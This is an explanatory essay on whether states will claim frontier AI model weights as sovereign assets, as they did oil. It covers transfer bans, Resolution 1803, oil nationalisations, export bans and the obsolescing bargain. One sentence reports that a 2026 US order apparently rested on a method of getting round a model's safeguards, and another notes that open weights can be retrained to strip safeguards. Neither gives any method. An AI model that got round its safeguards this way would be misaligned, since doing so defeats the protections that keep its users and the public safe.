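# Will states treat frontier AI model weights as sovereign assets, as they treated oil?

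## What model weights are and what resource nationalism means

Resource nationalism is the tendency of states to claim ownership of a valuable resource, a larger share of the profits from it, or control over its export. Most research on it concerns oil and minerals. In 2026 it became reasonable to ask whether states will make the same claims over the weights of frontier AI models, the files of numbers that make the most capable models work. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It lifted the order within three weeks (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions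 on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026).

Oil lies under the ground of a particular country, whereas model weights are a file that a firm makes and can copy. The comparison therefore depends on what a state would be claiming.

### Weights, API access and open weights

A modern AI model is a very large formula, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers in it. These numbers start out random. During training, software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over a huge body of text. Later rounds adjust the same numbers using graded answers and practice tasks. When the developer is satisfied, it saves the final numbers in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

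Making such a file takes data, computing power and skilled staff. Even a specialised model can require a supercomputer. ORNL, the US national laboratory at Oak Ridge, quotes a member of a team building one for the nuclear industry, who said they needed a supercomputer to process a "tremendous amount of data" many times. Frontier models require far more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and national capability, describes an extraordinary demand for investment capital and shortages of the specialised chips and memory.

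Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a sense of the scale because its file is public. The file holds 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. Running the model takes much more hardware. Notebookcheck suggests a server such as Nvidia's DGX B200, which has 1,440 gigabytes of memory on its graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Even this looks like a minimum, since the file is slightly larger than that. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one fragment of text, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but which ones it uses changes from fragment to fragment, so an operator who wants reasonable speed has to keep nearly all of them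 in memory.

People sometimes move weights physically. Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that in May 2025 OpenAI sent the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases with armed security. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network.

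Los Alamos has a copy of the model on its own machine, which very few of OpenAI's customers have. Most users have access through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program calls another. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, and get answers back without receiving the file. The developer can end that access at any moment. When the June order arrived, Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

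Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own equipment, whereas users can reach closed models only through a paid API (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). They can also retrain the model, and can remove its safeguards in the process. The developer cannot recall the copies. It can attach a licence, but can enforce it only against people whom a court can reach. Moonshot's terms for an earlier model, K2, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, as Willison noted.

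What an export rule covers depends on whether it restricts the weights file or access to the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through APIs. The American order restricted access by foreigners, both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A statement that a state has "banned the export of a model" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind of restriction the state imposed.

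### The three claims

Resource nationalism covers three kinds of claim, usually against private or foreign firms.

- An *ownership claim* is a state's attempt to own or direct the firm or the asset. It can be as mild as a minority shareholding or as complete as full nationalisation.
- A *windfall claim* is a demand for a larger share of unusually high profits or value, through royalties, special taxes or free shares. The target is what economists call rent: income above what is needed to keep a producer in business. If a firm would willingly pump oil at $20 a barrel and the price is $80, then $60 is rent, and the state can in principle take a good deal of it without stopping production.
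- A *transfer ban* is a rule that forbids or licenses moving the asset, or giving access to it, across borders or to foreigners.

A state can make one of these claims without the others. It can tax a mine heavily without restricting exports, or ban exports by a firm in which it holds no shares. Both of the 2026 measures are transfer bans, one imposed and withdrawn, the other proposed. Neither gives a government a share in a developer or its profits.

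The two governments' measures count as resource nationalism because the definition depends on what the state claims, not on its motive. One could fairly object that they belong with controls on missile parts rather than with the politics of oil, since both governments gave security as a reason. Anthropic understood the American order to rest on a reported method of getting round one model's safeguards, and China's commerce ministry spoke of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The motive does affect what to expect next. A government worried about a specific danger has reason to lift its ban when the danger passes, but one that wants income or leverage does not.

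### Permanent sovereignty over natural resources

States that took over oil fields could appeal to the legal principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources. Its best-known statement is the UN General Assembly's Resolution 1803, *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962). The United Nations' legal history, *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, traces the principle to two debates of the early 1950s, one about financing development in poor countries and the other about self-determination in the draft human rights covenants. In April 1952 Chile proposed that the right of peoples to self-determination should include permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. The Assembly set up a commission on the subject in 1958, and in 1961 the commission adopted a declaration based on another Chilean draft.

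The vote on 14 December 1962 was 87 to 2, with 12 abstentions. France and South Africa voted against, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The Soviet Union, eight delegations from its bloc, Burma, Cuba and Ghana abstained. The United States and Britain, home to most of the large oil companies, voted in favour.

That is less odd than it looks, because the text gives investors considerable protection. It offers some support for all three claims, but attaches a condition to each. Paragraph 2 lets peoples and nations authorise, restrict or prohibit the exploration, development and disposition of their resources, which is broad enough to support an export ban. Paragraph 3 requires the investor and the state to share profits in proportions "freely agreed upon, in each case", which gives little support to a state that raises its share by decree halfway through a contract. Paragraph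 8 also requires states to observe in good faith the investment agreements they have freely entered.

Paragraph 4 of the resolution permits a state to nationalise property on grounds of public utility, security or the national interest, and requires it to pay the owner "appropriate compensation". The resolution sets no sum or method of valuation. It refers to both the state's own rules and international law, but does not specify which prevails if they lead to different amounts. Disputes go first through that state's legal system, then to arbitration if the parties agree.

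None of this was written with software in mind, and it is hard to apply to software. The text refers throughout to "natural wealth and resources", and the activities it regulates begin with exploration. It assumes that what lies in a country's soil belongs to its people because it was there before any company came to dig it up. But a firm makes model weights, often from text written all over the world and on chips from abroad, and could have made them in another country.

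Training data is probably the best basis for extending resource nationalism to model weights. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights of ownership, control, access and possession over data about themselves since 1998. One could similarly argue that a people has a stake in a model trained on its language and records. But that would be a claim to the data, and it would not obviously give any one people title to a model also trained on everybody else's data.

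A government that wants to control a developer on its own territory hardly needs the principle, because it can use ordinary domestic law. The American order cited national security authorities, and the Chinese proposal amends an existing catalogue of technologies under export control. The gap in Resolution 1803 matters more to a state that wants a say over a foreign company's weights, because it would need another basis for its claim.

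### Home, host and customer states

A developer's *home state* is the state where it is based, which is the United States for Anthropic and OpenAI and China for Moonshot. A *host state* is one where a developer's models or data centres are located. Norway and the United Arab Emirates are examples, as OpenAI announced computing projects in both countries in 2025. A *customer state* only buys access. The roles can overlap, and a host is usually a customer too. In Norway, for instance, OpenAI and its partners promised local start-ups and researchers priority access to the site's computing power.

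In oil, the claims came mostly from host states, the countries that had the oil, against foreign firms. When a host state nationalised a firm's operations, the firm's home state often backed the firm. Iran, for example, was the host state of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, and Britain was its home state.

So far, the main state claiming control over model weights has been the developer's home state. An oil company in trouble abroad could ask its own government for help, but Anthropic's trouble in June 2026 was with its own government, so it could only comply, argue publicly and negotiate. A home state's transfer ban also burdens foreign users, who have no vote there. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that if frontier AI becomes important to defending a country's critical infrastructure, dependence on models under foreign control is a serious national security exposure.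 Countries that only subscribe to a model also have less to bargain with than the host states that had oil in their own territory.

### Who compares AI with oil, and where the comparison gives out

The comparison with oil is older than the current models. Clive Humby is said to have coined the phrase "data is the new oil" in 2006. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, said the 20th century ran on oil and steel, while the 21st "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, prefers to compare its "AI factories" with power stations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments that every country needs "sovereign AI", which Nvidia, a seller of AI infrastructure, defines as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks.

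Humby meant data, Helberg meant computing power and minerals, and Nvidia means the chips and the buildings around them. A developer combines all of these to produce weights, so we can learn little about who will claim the weights from a slogan about any one input.

Yew and colleagues make the most careful comparison with oil. They compare the sale of "sovereign" AI products to governments with the conduct of American and British oil companies in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, spoke of an "Arabian-American Partnership" and presented itself as helping to build the Saudi state, and they find similar language in Nvidia's material. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company responded to royalty disputes with elaborate formulas, which kept the argument on technical details and away from the question of who should control the oil. The researchers suspect that technical "sovereignty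 controls" in cloud computing may have the same effect today.

Yew and colleagues also say where the analogy fails. Foreign oil companies signed contracts with governments to gain access to something the host territory already had. In sovereign AI, the company offers to develop the resource for the country, so the relationship seems reversed. Oil is also tied to a place, whereas promoters describe AI as something any country can "grow". They don't think these differences absolve the companies, because a firm that appears to be bringing a resource may still be taking land, electricity and data, and the sales talk makes that harder to notice.

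The limits placed on the comparison are sound, but they concern a seller and the state that buys from it. The oil side of the comparison covers the period before nationalisation, when companies still held the concessions. A home state that forbids its own firm to share a model doesn't fit either side very well.

One of their historical points also applies to weights. In the 1970s, new kinds of contract replaced the old oil concessions and gave the producing countries authority on paper, but these countries often knew too little about the companies' operations to use it. Similarly, if a government obtained a copy of a frontier model's weights but had no people who could run the model, test it and train its successor, it would own a file that loses value with each new release.

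## Why states nationalised oil

Before the 1970s most oil-producing countries lacked even formal authority over their own oil. They had signed it away in concessions, contracts that gave a company the sole right to look for oil in an area and sell what it found, in return for payments to the government. According to Ostrowski's *The Twilight of Resource Nationalism*, the disputed concessions of the Middle East covered an average of 88 per cent of the country and ran for an average of 82 years, during which the governments had promised not to raise tax rates. Seven Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, dominated the business. The American ones had looked abroad partly because they feared that their home fields would soon run down, even though the United States produced 64 per cent of the world's oil in 1920, according to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*.

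National oil companies, which belong wholly or mainly to a state, owned less than 10 per cent of their countries' oil industries in 1970 and 68 per cent by the end of the decade. By 2012 they controlled between 73 and 95 per cent of the world's oil reserves, according to *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014). The range is wide because reserves can be credited either to the state that owns a field or to the firms that produce from it.

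### Libya, 1955 to 1974

Libya passed its petroleum law in 1955 and invited in foreign companies, favouring "independents", firms outside the big seven. Fuad Kabazi, a former petroleum minister, later explained that Libya wanted to find oil quickly and that the independents had few interests elsewhere in the Eastern Hemisphere. The journalist Anthony Sampson adds that they had no reason to hold production back to protect other fields. By 1970 Exxon was the largest producer, at 750,000 barrels a day, but the independents together pumped half of Libya's oil. Libya's reliance on independents later helped the government, because a firm with most of its foreign oil in Libya had little choice but to settle, whereas Exxon could supply its customers from other countries.

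The companies paid tax at 50 per cent. The large ones paid it on the "posted" price, an official price above the market price, while the independents at first paid on the market price. Army officers led by Muammar Gaddafi seized power on 1 September 1969. In October 1970 they raised the posted price and increased the tax rate to 55 per cent, and Iran and Kuwait followed in November, according to Historydraft's *1973 oil crisis*.

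The next increase came through collective bargaining. In April 1971 Libya concluded five weeks of talks in Tripoli on behalf of itself, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Iraq. According to Historydraft, the posted price of oil delivered to the Mediterranean rose from $2.55 to $3.45 a barrel, with further annual rises, and the tax rate rose to 60 per cent. Ignoring production costs, the revenue of a government that had been taking 55 per cent rose from about $1.40 to $2.07 a barrel.

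Takeovers began that winter. On 7 December 1971 Libya nationalised everything BP owned in the country, mainly because Britain had failed to stop Iran from occupying three Persian Gulf islands under nominal British protection at the end of November. In August 1973 the ruling Revolutionary Command Council took 51 per cent of Occidental Petroleum's Libyan business. The decree (DCAF, *Law No. 44 of 1973*, 1973) opens by citing the petroleum law of 1955, the commercial code and a 1970 law on the national oil company, presenting the seizure as ordinary legislation. On 1 September, the fourth anniversary of the coup, the council took 51 per cent of nine more international companies. In February 1974 it took the rest of three American ones.

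Libyan oil sold for $2.21 a barrel in August 1969. By January 1974 it cost $15.77, according to *Les problèmes de développement économique*, a French account of Libya's economy. Most of that rise came after October 1973, when Arab producers cut off exports to the United States and other countries. By then Libya had already taken over BP's operations there and majority stakes in those of most other oil companies. The Libyan government had also caused some of the earlier price rises. Both facts complicate the usual claim that high prices lead to nationalisation.

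### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon gave the standard explanation of why deals like Libya's do not last. He argued that a foreign investor loses bargaining power to the host state after spending money it cannot recover, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain.

Before it invests, the company is in a stronger position than the government. Nobody knows whether there is oil, drilling is expensive, and the company can go elsewhere. Vernon wrote in 1971 that investors would enter the "dark and chilly waters of a less developed country" only on attractive terms, so a government that wants its oil found has to offer such terms. The government gains too, because the company bears most of the early cost and risk.

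Once the company strikes oil, its bargaining position weakens. Wells, pipelines and terminals cannot move to another country, so the threat to leave loses most of its force. The risk that justified the generous terms has also gone, and the old contract looks bad to a government that now sees only the profits. Meanwhile, the state's engineers gain experience, and its officials find out what other governments receive. Erika Weinthal's review in *Book Review Roundtable*, introduced by Bauerle Danzman, stresses that knowledge of other firms' contracts helps a government press for better terms.

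Competition between companies speeds this up. Vernon thought that events would have gone differently without the independents, which began to enter the Middle East in 1954. Ostrowski notes that more than three hundred private firms and fifty state-owned ones joined the international oil industry between 1953 and 1972. A government that fell out with one company could increasingly find another to buy its oil or run its fields.

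Oil companies have tried to slow nationalisation by investing gradually, which gives the state a reason to wait while more investment is still to come. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), summarised in FREE Policy Briefs, studied all the major oil companies' fields that started production between 1974 and 1999. Investment, output and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones.

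The obsolescing bargain explains why the state can demand more, but not why it would take the fields instead of raising the tax.

### Why seize a field when the state could tax it?

Seizing oil companies is usually less efficient than taxing them, because large foreign companies tend to produce oil more cheaply than a new state operator. The state should therefore do better by leaving them in place and taxing them heavily when the oil price is high. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, tried to explain why governments nationalise anyway.

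The working paper *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* explains nationalisation by the inability of either the government or the company to make a binding promise. The government cannot commit itself not to seize the fields, because it is both a party to the contract and the authority that would have to enforce it. The company cannot commit itself to pay very high taxes, because if a tax bill exceeded everything it expected to earn in the country afterwards, it would do better to keep the year's revenue and leave. This limits what the state can rely on collecting, even in a boom.

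These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A foreign firm pays the state 70 a year, which is the maximum. If the state ran the fields itself, it would earn 60 in a normal year and 180 in a boom year. It has no reason to seize them in a normal year, since it would lose 10 that year and every year after. In a boom year it would gain 180 − 70 = 110, then lose 10 in each later year if those years are all normal.

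Whether 110 now is worth it depends on how much the government cares about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, the value today of one unit of income due next year. With a discount factor of *d*, losing 10 in every later year is equivalent to losing 10 × *d* / (1 − *d*) today.

| Discount factor | Immediate gain | Later losses, valued today | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
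| 0.90 | 110 | 90 | Seizes the fields |
| 0.95 | 110 | 190 | Leaves the firm in place |

The state's decision changes at a discount factor of about 0.917, so a small difference in patience is enough to make a reliable host expropriate, even with the same oil, firm and contract.

A boom-year payment of a little over 90 would have satisfied even the less patient government. The firm could perhaps afford that, but in the model the state cannot count on more than 70, because the firm would leave rather than pay more. So the state takes the fields, and the country earns 10 a year less from then on. Guriev and his co-authors call this kind of nationalisation inefficient, but it is the rational choice for a government that cannot get a better promise.

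Under the model, seizures should be more common when oil prices are high and where governments face few constraints. Courts and parliaments can offset a ruler's impatience by penalising broken promises.

### How often it happened, and when

In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists describe an early version of their test, covering 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. They extended political scientist Stephen Kobrin's list of seizures of foreign-owned oil producers. Most took place in the 1970s. Seizures almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then resumed in the 2000s. The link with price held when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geology or colonial history. These comparisons also showed that seizure was more likely when a country's institutions were weaker.

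The published article reports the same two results over a longer period, which runs to 2006 and includes the start of the next boom. The count of 73 comes from the earlier version.

Mahdavi instead counted a country as nationalising in the year it set up a majority state-owned oil company, then dropped it from the data unless it privatised the industry again. Libya therefore counts only once, however many companies it took over. On this measure, there have been just 45 nationalisations since the 1930s. His statistical sample covers 62 producing countries from 1945 to 2005, although the article's summary says 65 countries.

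For an average country in an average year, Mahdavi's estimated chance of nationalisation is about 1 per cent. He then asked how much various conditions changed it:

- **Price.** The chance rises to about 4 per cent when the oil price is three standard deviations above its average, which is an exceptional boom.
- **Institutions.** It falls from 3 per cent in a full autocracy to less than 1 per cent in a full democracy.
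- **OPEC membership.** It rises from 1 per cent to just under 5 per cent when a country joins the cartel of oil exporters, which Mahdavi uses as a rough sign that its leaders think the existing split of profits unfair.
- **Diffusion.** It rises when other countries have nationalised in the previous year, especially neighbours. The effect fades after about two years.

The spread of nationalisation from country to country makes sense if the main deterrent is retaliation. Mexico and Iran both faced oil embargoes after nationalising, in 1938 and 1951 respectively. As more countries take over their oil, the companies and their home governments find it harder to punish each one. Imitation also plays some part. When Brazil set up its national oil agency in the late 1930s, its planners cited the state companies of Bolivia and Argentina as models.

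These conditions can coincide. Between 1973 and 1974 the oil price rose by 4.5 standard deviations, the largest one-year jump in the sample, and the estimated chance of nationalisation rose from 9 to 34 per cent for Gabon and from 35 to 62 per cent for Qatar. In other years the chances are low. A country with a 4 per cent chance each year has about an 18 per cent chance of nationalising within five years.

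The model also misses some cases. It gives the United States a 10 per cent chance of nationalising its oil in 1974, although the country never did. It gives Uganda a 0.28 per cent chance in 2012, the year Uganda nationalised, though only by creating a holding company that produced almost nothing. Mahdavi warns against reading the results as strong proof of causation.

The effect of price is also hard to isolate because all countries face much the same world price in a given year, so anything else that affected many countries in 1973 and 1974 can look like a price effect. Comparing each country with itself over time does not remove this problem. There have been only two long booms since 1960, and producing states helped push up the price in the first. The evidence supports a link between booms and seizures, but it is less informative about how much of that link comes from the money.

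### What the contracts contained

A contract that gave the state a rising share of each additional dollar would reduce the temptation to nationalise. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, checked whether such contracts existed. They used a commercial tax simulator covering 2,468 contracts for 1,167 fields in 38 countries to calculate how much a government would receive at different oil prices, holding everything else constant.

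In almost every country, the government's income rose in a nearly straight line with the oil price. Norway received about 63 cents of each additional dollar per barrel whether oil stood at $60 or $100, and Britain about 45 cents. Angola was the only clear exception, and its share rose from 65 to 76 cents. Most contracts taxed production, revenue or profit and had no terms tied to the oil price. When the price soared, the government could see the company's profit per barrel soar too.

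Oddly, the two sides did not write a clause for this. The researchers suggest several reasons. Governments tend to reuse existing taxes, and steep tax rates encourage companies to shift profits abroad on paper. Negotiators may also avoid the subject, because a company that asks what happens if the state wants to seize the field implies that it distrusts its partner.

Stroebel and van Benthem explain seizure differently from Guriev and his co-authors. They doubt that companies often refuse to pay, because doing so could expose them to a lawsuit in their home country. In their account, many governments depend on oil revenue and need a steady income. Gabon, for example, had to cut its 2009 budget by 13 per cent after the oil price collapsed. A large company can bear such swings more easily, so it can in effect insure the government by paying it relatively well when the price is low and keeping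 more of the profit when the price is high. (Some states save oil income in a fund for the same purpose.) But the company then keeps the most money in the years when the field is most worth seizing.

If the company knew exactly how much a seizure would hurt the government through lawsuits, lost investment and political trouble, it could always pay just enough to prevent one. But it does not know, because much of the harm depends on domestic politics. It could pay enough to satisfy even the government with the least to lose, but then it could offer much less insurance. Sometimes both sides do better with a contract that carries some risk of seizure. On this view, even a well-drafted contract can end in nationalisation.

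The contracts fit the theory reasonably well. Governments under stronger legal constraints, and those more reliant on foreign investment, were better insured against price swings. Countries with a long history of production were less well insured, presumably because they could manage without the company. All the factors tested together account for at most about a fifth of the variation between contracts, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

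They also retested the timing of seizures. Guriev and his co-authors had included countries that produced no oil or gas and so had little to seize. After removing those countries, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in the oil price still added 0.84 percentage points to the annual chance of expropriation. A similar increase in past production, their measure of local expertise, added 0.79 points. The effect of institutions was less robust, since it was statistically significant with only one of the two indices of institutional quality.

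### Iran, Saudi Arabia and a fair share

Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, when the price was low and its government faced more constraints than most non-democratic governments. Theories based on price and institutions explain this case poorly. Mahdavi compares Iran with Saudi Arabia, which produced similar amounts by the late 1940s but did not begin to nationalise until 1974.

Between 1943 and 1951 Iran received an average of 27 per cent of the revenue from its oil, while Saudi Arabia received 62 per cent of the revenue from its own. Over a slightly longer period, Iran received $0.41 per ton and Saudi Arabia $3.16.

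Both governments asked for more. The Saudis asked Aramco, the American company that held their concession, whether it could pay them some of the income tax it paid in the United States. Aramco agreed, and in December 1950 it signed a deal to split profits equally. Much of the money came from the American treasury, so the United States in effect paid to keep the Saudi government content.

In 1949 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company offered to raise its payments to Iran modestly, to seven shillings a ton. Hossein Makki, an opposition member of parliament, pointed out that Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and that Venezuela received about thirty. Britain told the Iranian prime minister to take the offer or leave it, and refused to split profits equally. Parliament rejected the agreement twice. In March 1951 an extremist group assassinated the prime minister, Ali Razmara, who had just spoken against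 nationalisation. Thirteen days later parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry.

Makki complained about what others got, and the Shah had a similar complaint twenty years later. In 1971 he accepted a tax increase that seemed fair, then learned that the companies had promised the Arab states more. He demanded a new arrangement and took over operations in 1973, as Mahdavi recounts in an article for ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University.

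Comparing two countries cannot prove that unfairness caused nationalisation. Iran also had a contested parliament and a mass movement, which Saudi Arabia did not. The 1949 offer that Iran rejected would have brought its revenue split close to Saudi Arabia's, so years of resentment probably mattered as much as the terms. Saudi Arabia also nationalised its oil eventually, despite its better deal, so a fair split seems only to have delayed nationalisation.

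### Owning a resource and operating it

In his 2020 book *Power Grab*, Mahdavi distinguishes states that own their oil but let private firms produce it from states that run production themselves. He calls the second arrangement operational nationalisation. His earlier count had combined the two. He classified the oil companies of 187 countries this way over 116 years, though only about 70 of the countries are major producers.

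State oil companies with similar names do very different work. In Saudi Arabia and Kuwait they run the fields, and foreign firms do specific tasks for a fee. In Angola and Kazakhstan they take part in production, but foreign firms operate most fields. In Nigeria and Brunei they mainly supervise. The Democratic Republic of Congo nationalised its oil in 1999, and its state company does little except collect taxes and royalties. Bolivia's vice president, Álvaro García Linera, also described a role for foreign companies in a 2007 interview quoted by VoxEU. He said they could stay and make money but could no longer own the oil and gas.

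Mahdavi finds that states that run oil production collect more revenue. A government can tax its own company harder than a private one that might leave, and it can more easily find out what production really costs. But there may be less to collect over time. Stroebel and van Benthem cite estimates that national oil companies are 21 to 48 per cent less efficient than private ones.

From this trade-off, Mahdavi concludes that insecure leaders are more likely than secure ones to take over production, since they need money quickly and may not be in office to suffer the losses. Earlier scholars had expected the opposite, because secure leaders could survive the consequences. In the earlier illustration, suppose the ruler has a discount factor of 0.95 but also expects a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power, and does not care what happens afterwards. The effective discount factor falls to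 about 0.90, the later losses shrink from 190 to about 93, and the ruler now seizes the fields.

Bauerle Danzman offers a different explanation for the same pattern. A company may refuse to renegotiate with a weak leader because it expects the leader to be replaced soon. The leader then seizes the fields because bargaining has failed. If so, weak leaders seize because they cannot get the deal that a strong leader would, rather than because they prefer seizure. Both accounts predict that weakness and seizure go together, so evidence of that correlation cannot show which is right.

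John Duffield, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that even operating the wells may not be enough. After 1973 the Shah controlled production, but the oil companies largely kept Iran from selling on the open market. To get the full value of its oil, a state needed the field, the skill to run it and access to buyers.

### Has the term become too broad?

Ostrowski argues that the takeovers of the 1960s and 1970s were part of decolonisation. Newly assertive states were ending concessions that had given foreign companies most of their territory for generations, and they drew on anti-colonial thought, including the idea of permanent sovereignty over natural resources. He sees the disputes of the 2000s as mostly arguments about the terms of particular contracts. Scholars and journalists obscure this difference, he says, when they use "resource nationalism" for all sorts of tension between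 states and extractive companies, which people then attribute to high prices and an obsolescing bargain.

Ostrowski's best example is Sakhalin-2, a Russian oil and gas project that Shell led. Under the contract, the state received only royalties until the companies had recovered all their costs. The contract set no cap on those costs, which more than doubled. Russian officials investigated environmental violations, and in 2006 Shell sold control to the state gas company, Gazprom. Ostrowski thinks Russia would have contested these terms even if the oil price had been low. Venezuela took larger stakes in its oil projects in 2007, but BP and Statoil stayed on as minority partners.

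He also cites a 2011 study by Kennedy and Tiede of cases from 1960 to 2006, which found little evidence that high prices cause nationalisation. They argue that governments could get more revenue by renegotiating, and that nationalisation has more to do with strategic control and links with the rest of the economy. *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* (2016), a study of Venezuela, also contrasts their result with that of Guriev and his co-authors, so the role of price is still disputed.

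Decolonisation cannot explain every case either. Canada, a rich democracy that had not recently thrown off colonial rule, created a national oil company, Petro-Canada, in 1975. Mahdavi's model gives Canada an unusually high chance of nationalising at about that time, largely because of the oil price. Ideas about sovereignty may explain why so many countries wanted control of their oil, while prices and the example of neighbours help explain when they acted.

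The complaint about the label is partly justified. Ostrowski quotes Arbatli, who finds in *Resource nationalism revisited* (2018) that resource nationalism is increasingly hard to tell from ordinary regulation. The distinction is easier to draw if the term is defined by what a state claims rather than by its motive. Russia's acquisition of control over Sakhalin-2 is then an ownership claim, whatever the reason for it. But this definition is so broad that a count of cases is not very informative by itself, because a five-point tax increase counts the same as the loss of an entire industry.

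## Export bans on crude oil, nickel and rare earths

Researchers who study nationalisation count seizures of companies, so their results are little help in predicting when a government will ban exports or for how long. The evidence on such bans comes mostly from individual cases, and three are especially useful here. The United States banned its own firms from exporting crude oil for forty years. Indonesia banned nickel ore exports to get foreign companies to build smelters there. China restricts exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

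### The 1973 embargo and the buyers' agency

From October 1973 to March 1974, Arab producers refused to sell oil to the United States, both to retaliate for its actions in that year's Arab-Israeli war and to gain leverage over its foreign policy. But because oil is much the same wherever it comes from, buyers who lost Arab supplies bid for oil from other producers, and the price rose for all importers.

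The embargo was only one cause of the damage. Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo* also lists the floating of the dollar, the weakening of the big Western oil companies and the loss of spare capacity in the East Texas fields. The loss of spare capacity probably mattered a great deal. The Arab producers' 1967 embargo failed partly because American fields could still raise their output, which they could no longer do by 1973.

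OPEC's revenue rose from $23 billion in 1972 to $140 billion in 1977, according to Atkinson's *OPEC and the post-war evolution of the oil industry, part 2* (2024). A group of industrialised oil importers responded by founding the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris in 1974. The IEA describes its first mandate as securing oil supplies, which included a system for collective action during disruptions and policies to save energy.

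Each IEA member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, according to the agency's *Oil security and emergency response*. A country with net imports of two million barrels a day therefore needs 180 million barrels in stock. If it lost a third of those imports, the stock could cover the shortfall for 270 days, well beyond the roughly five months the embargo lasted. Many members hold more than required. In February 2013, Britain had 265 days' worth and South Korea 216, according to World Oil (2013).

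By then the IEA had coordinated three releases of oil stocks: before the Gulf War in 1991, after two hurricanes in 2005, and during the Libyan disruptions of 2011. None was a response to an export ban, so they show that the system works in a shortage but not that it deters an embargo.

### American crude oil, 1975 to 2015

The embargo also persuaded the US Congress to keep American oil at home. An older reason to restrict exports was that Washington was holding down the domestic price of oil, which gave producers a motive to sell abroad at the higher world price, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Crude Oil Export Policy* (2014) recounts. Without export controls, producers could have avoided the price controls by exporting. In 1975 Congress told the president to prohibit crude exports but allowed him to make exceptions in the national interest.

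The exceptions were narrow. Companies could get licences to export crude for use in Canada, oil from Alaska's Cook Inlet, and up to 25,000 barrels a day of heavy Californian crude. In 1996 President Clinton also allowed exports from Alaska's North Slope. The Commerce Department reviewed other applications case by case. It rejected none in the several years before 2014, but that is weak evidence of leniency, because exporters knew the rules and mostly applied to sell to Canada. It had never approved a swap of American crude for oil from a country that did not border the United States.

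For three decades the ban had little effect. American output was falling and the country needed imports, so producers had little surplus to sell abroad. Foreign buyers could get crude elsewhere, and the ban gave them no reason to build stockpiles or open new fields. Its duration is therefore weak evidence that export bans can last under pressure.

Shale oil brought pressure to lift the US ban on crude exports. US output rose from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to 9.4 million in 2015, according to *Crude Oil Markets* (2020), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). At one point in 2011, the main American crude sold for about $31 a barrel less than international crude, in 2019 dollars. The ban was only part of the reason. Pipeline capacity was also short, and many American refineries were equipped for heavy crude, while the new oil was light.

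The ban did not cover refined products, so refiners could buy crude at a discount and sell petrol and diesel at world prices. Motorists therefore did not benefit from the cheap crude. Exports of petroleum products and similar liquids grew from nearly 1.4 million barrels a day in 2007 to about 4.1 million in August 2014. The legal definition of crude excluded anything that had gone through a distillation tower, and the Congressional Research Service expected companies to look for the least processing that would make their oil exportable.

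Studies reviewed in GAO's *Changing Crude Oil Markets* (2014) suggested that ending the crude export ban would raise American crude prices by $2 to $8 a barrel and probably lower consumer fuel prices. At 2015 output, that increase would have earned producers roughly $19 million to $75 million more a day. Many independent refiners opposed repeal because they stood to lose their discount on American crude.

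Congress repealed the ban in December 2015 and made concessions to opponents of the repeal. Independent refiners got a more generous tax deduction for transport costs. Shipowners had wanted a rule that exports must travel on American-flagged ships, but instead got a larger subsidy for each ship in a defence reserve programme, up from $3.1 million to about $5 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113* also notes that the president kept the power to restrict crude exports again for up to a year at a time, for instance after declaring a national emergency.

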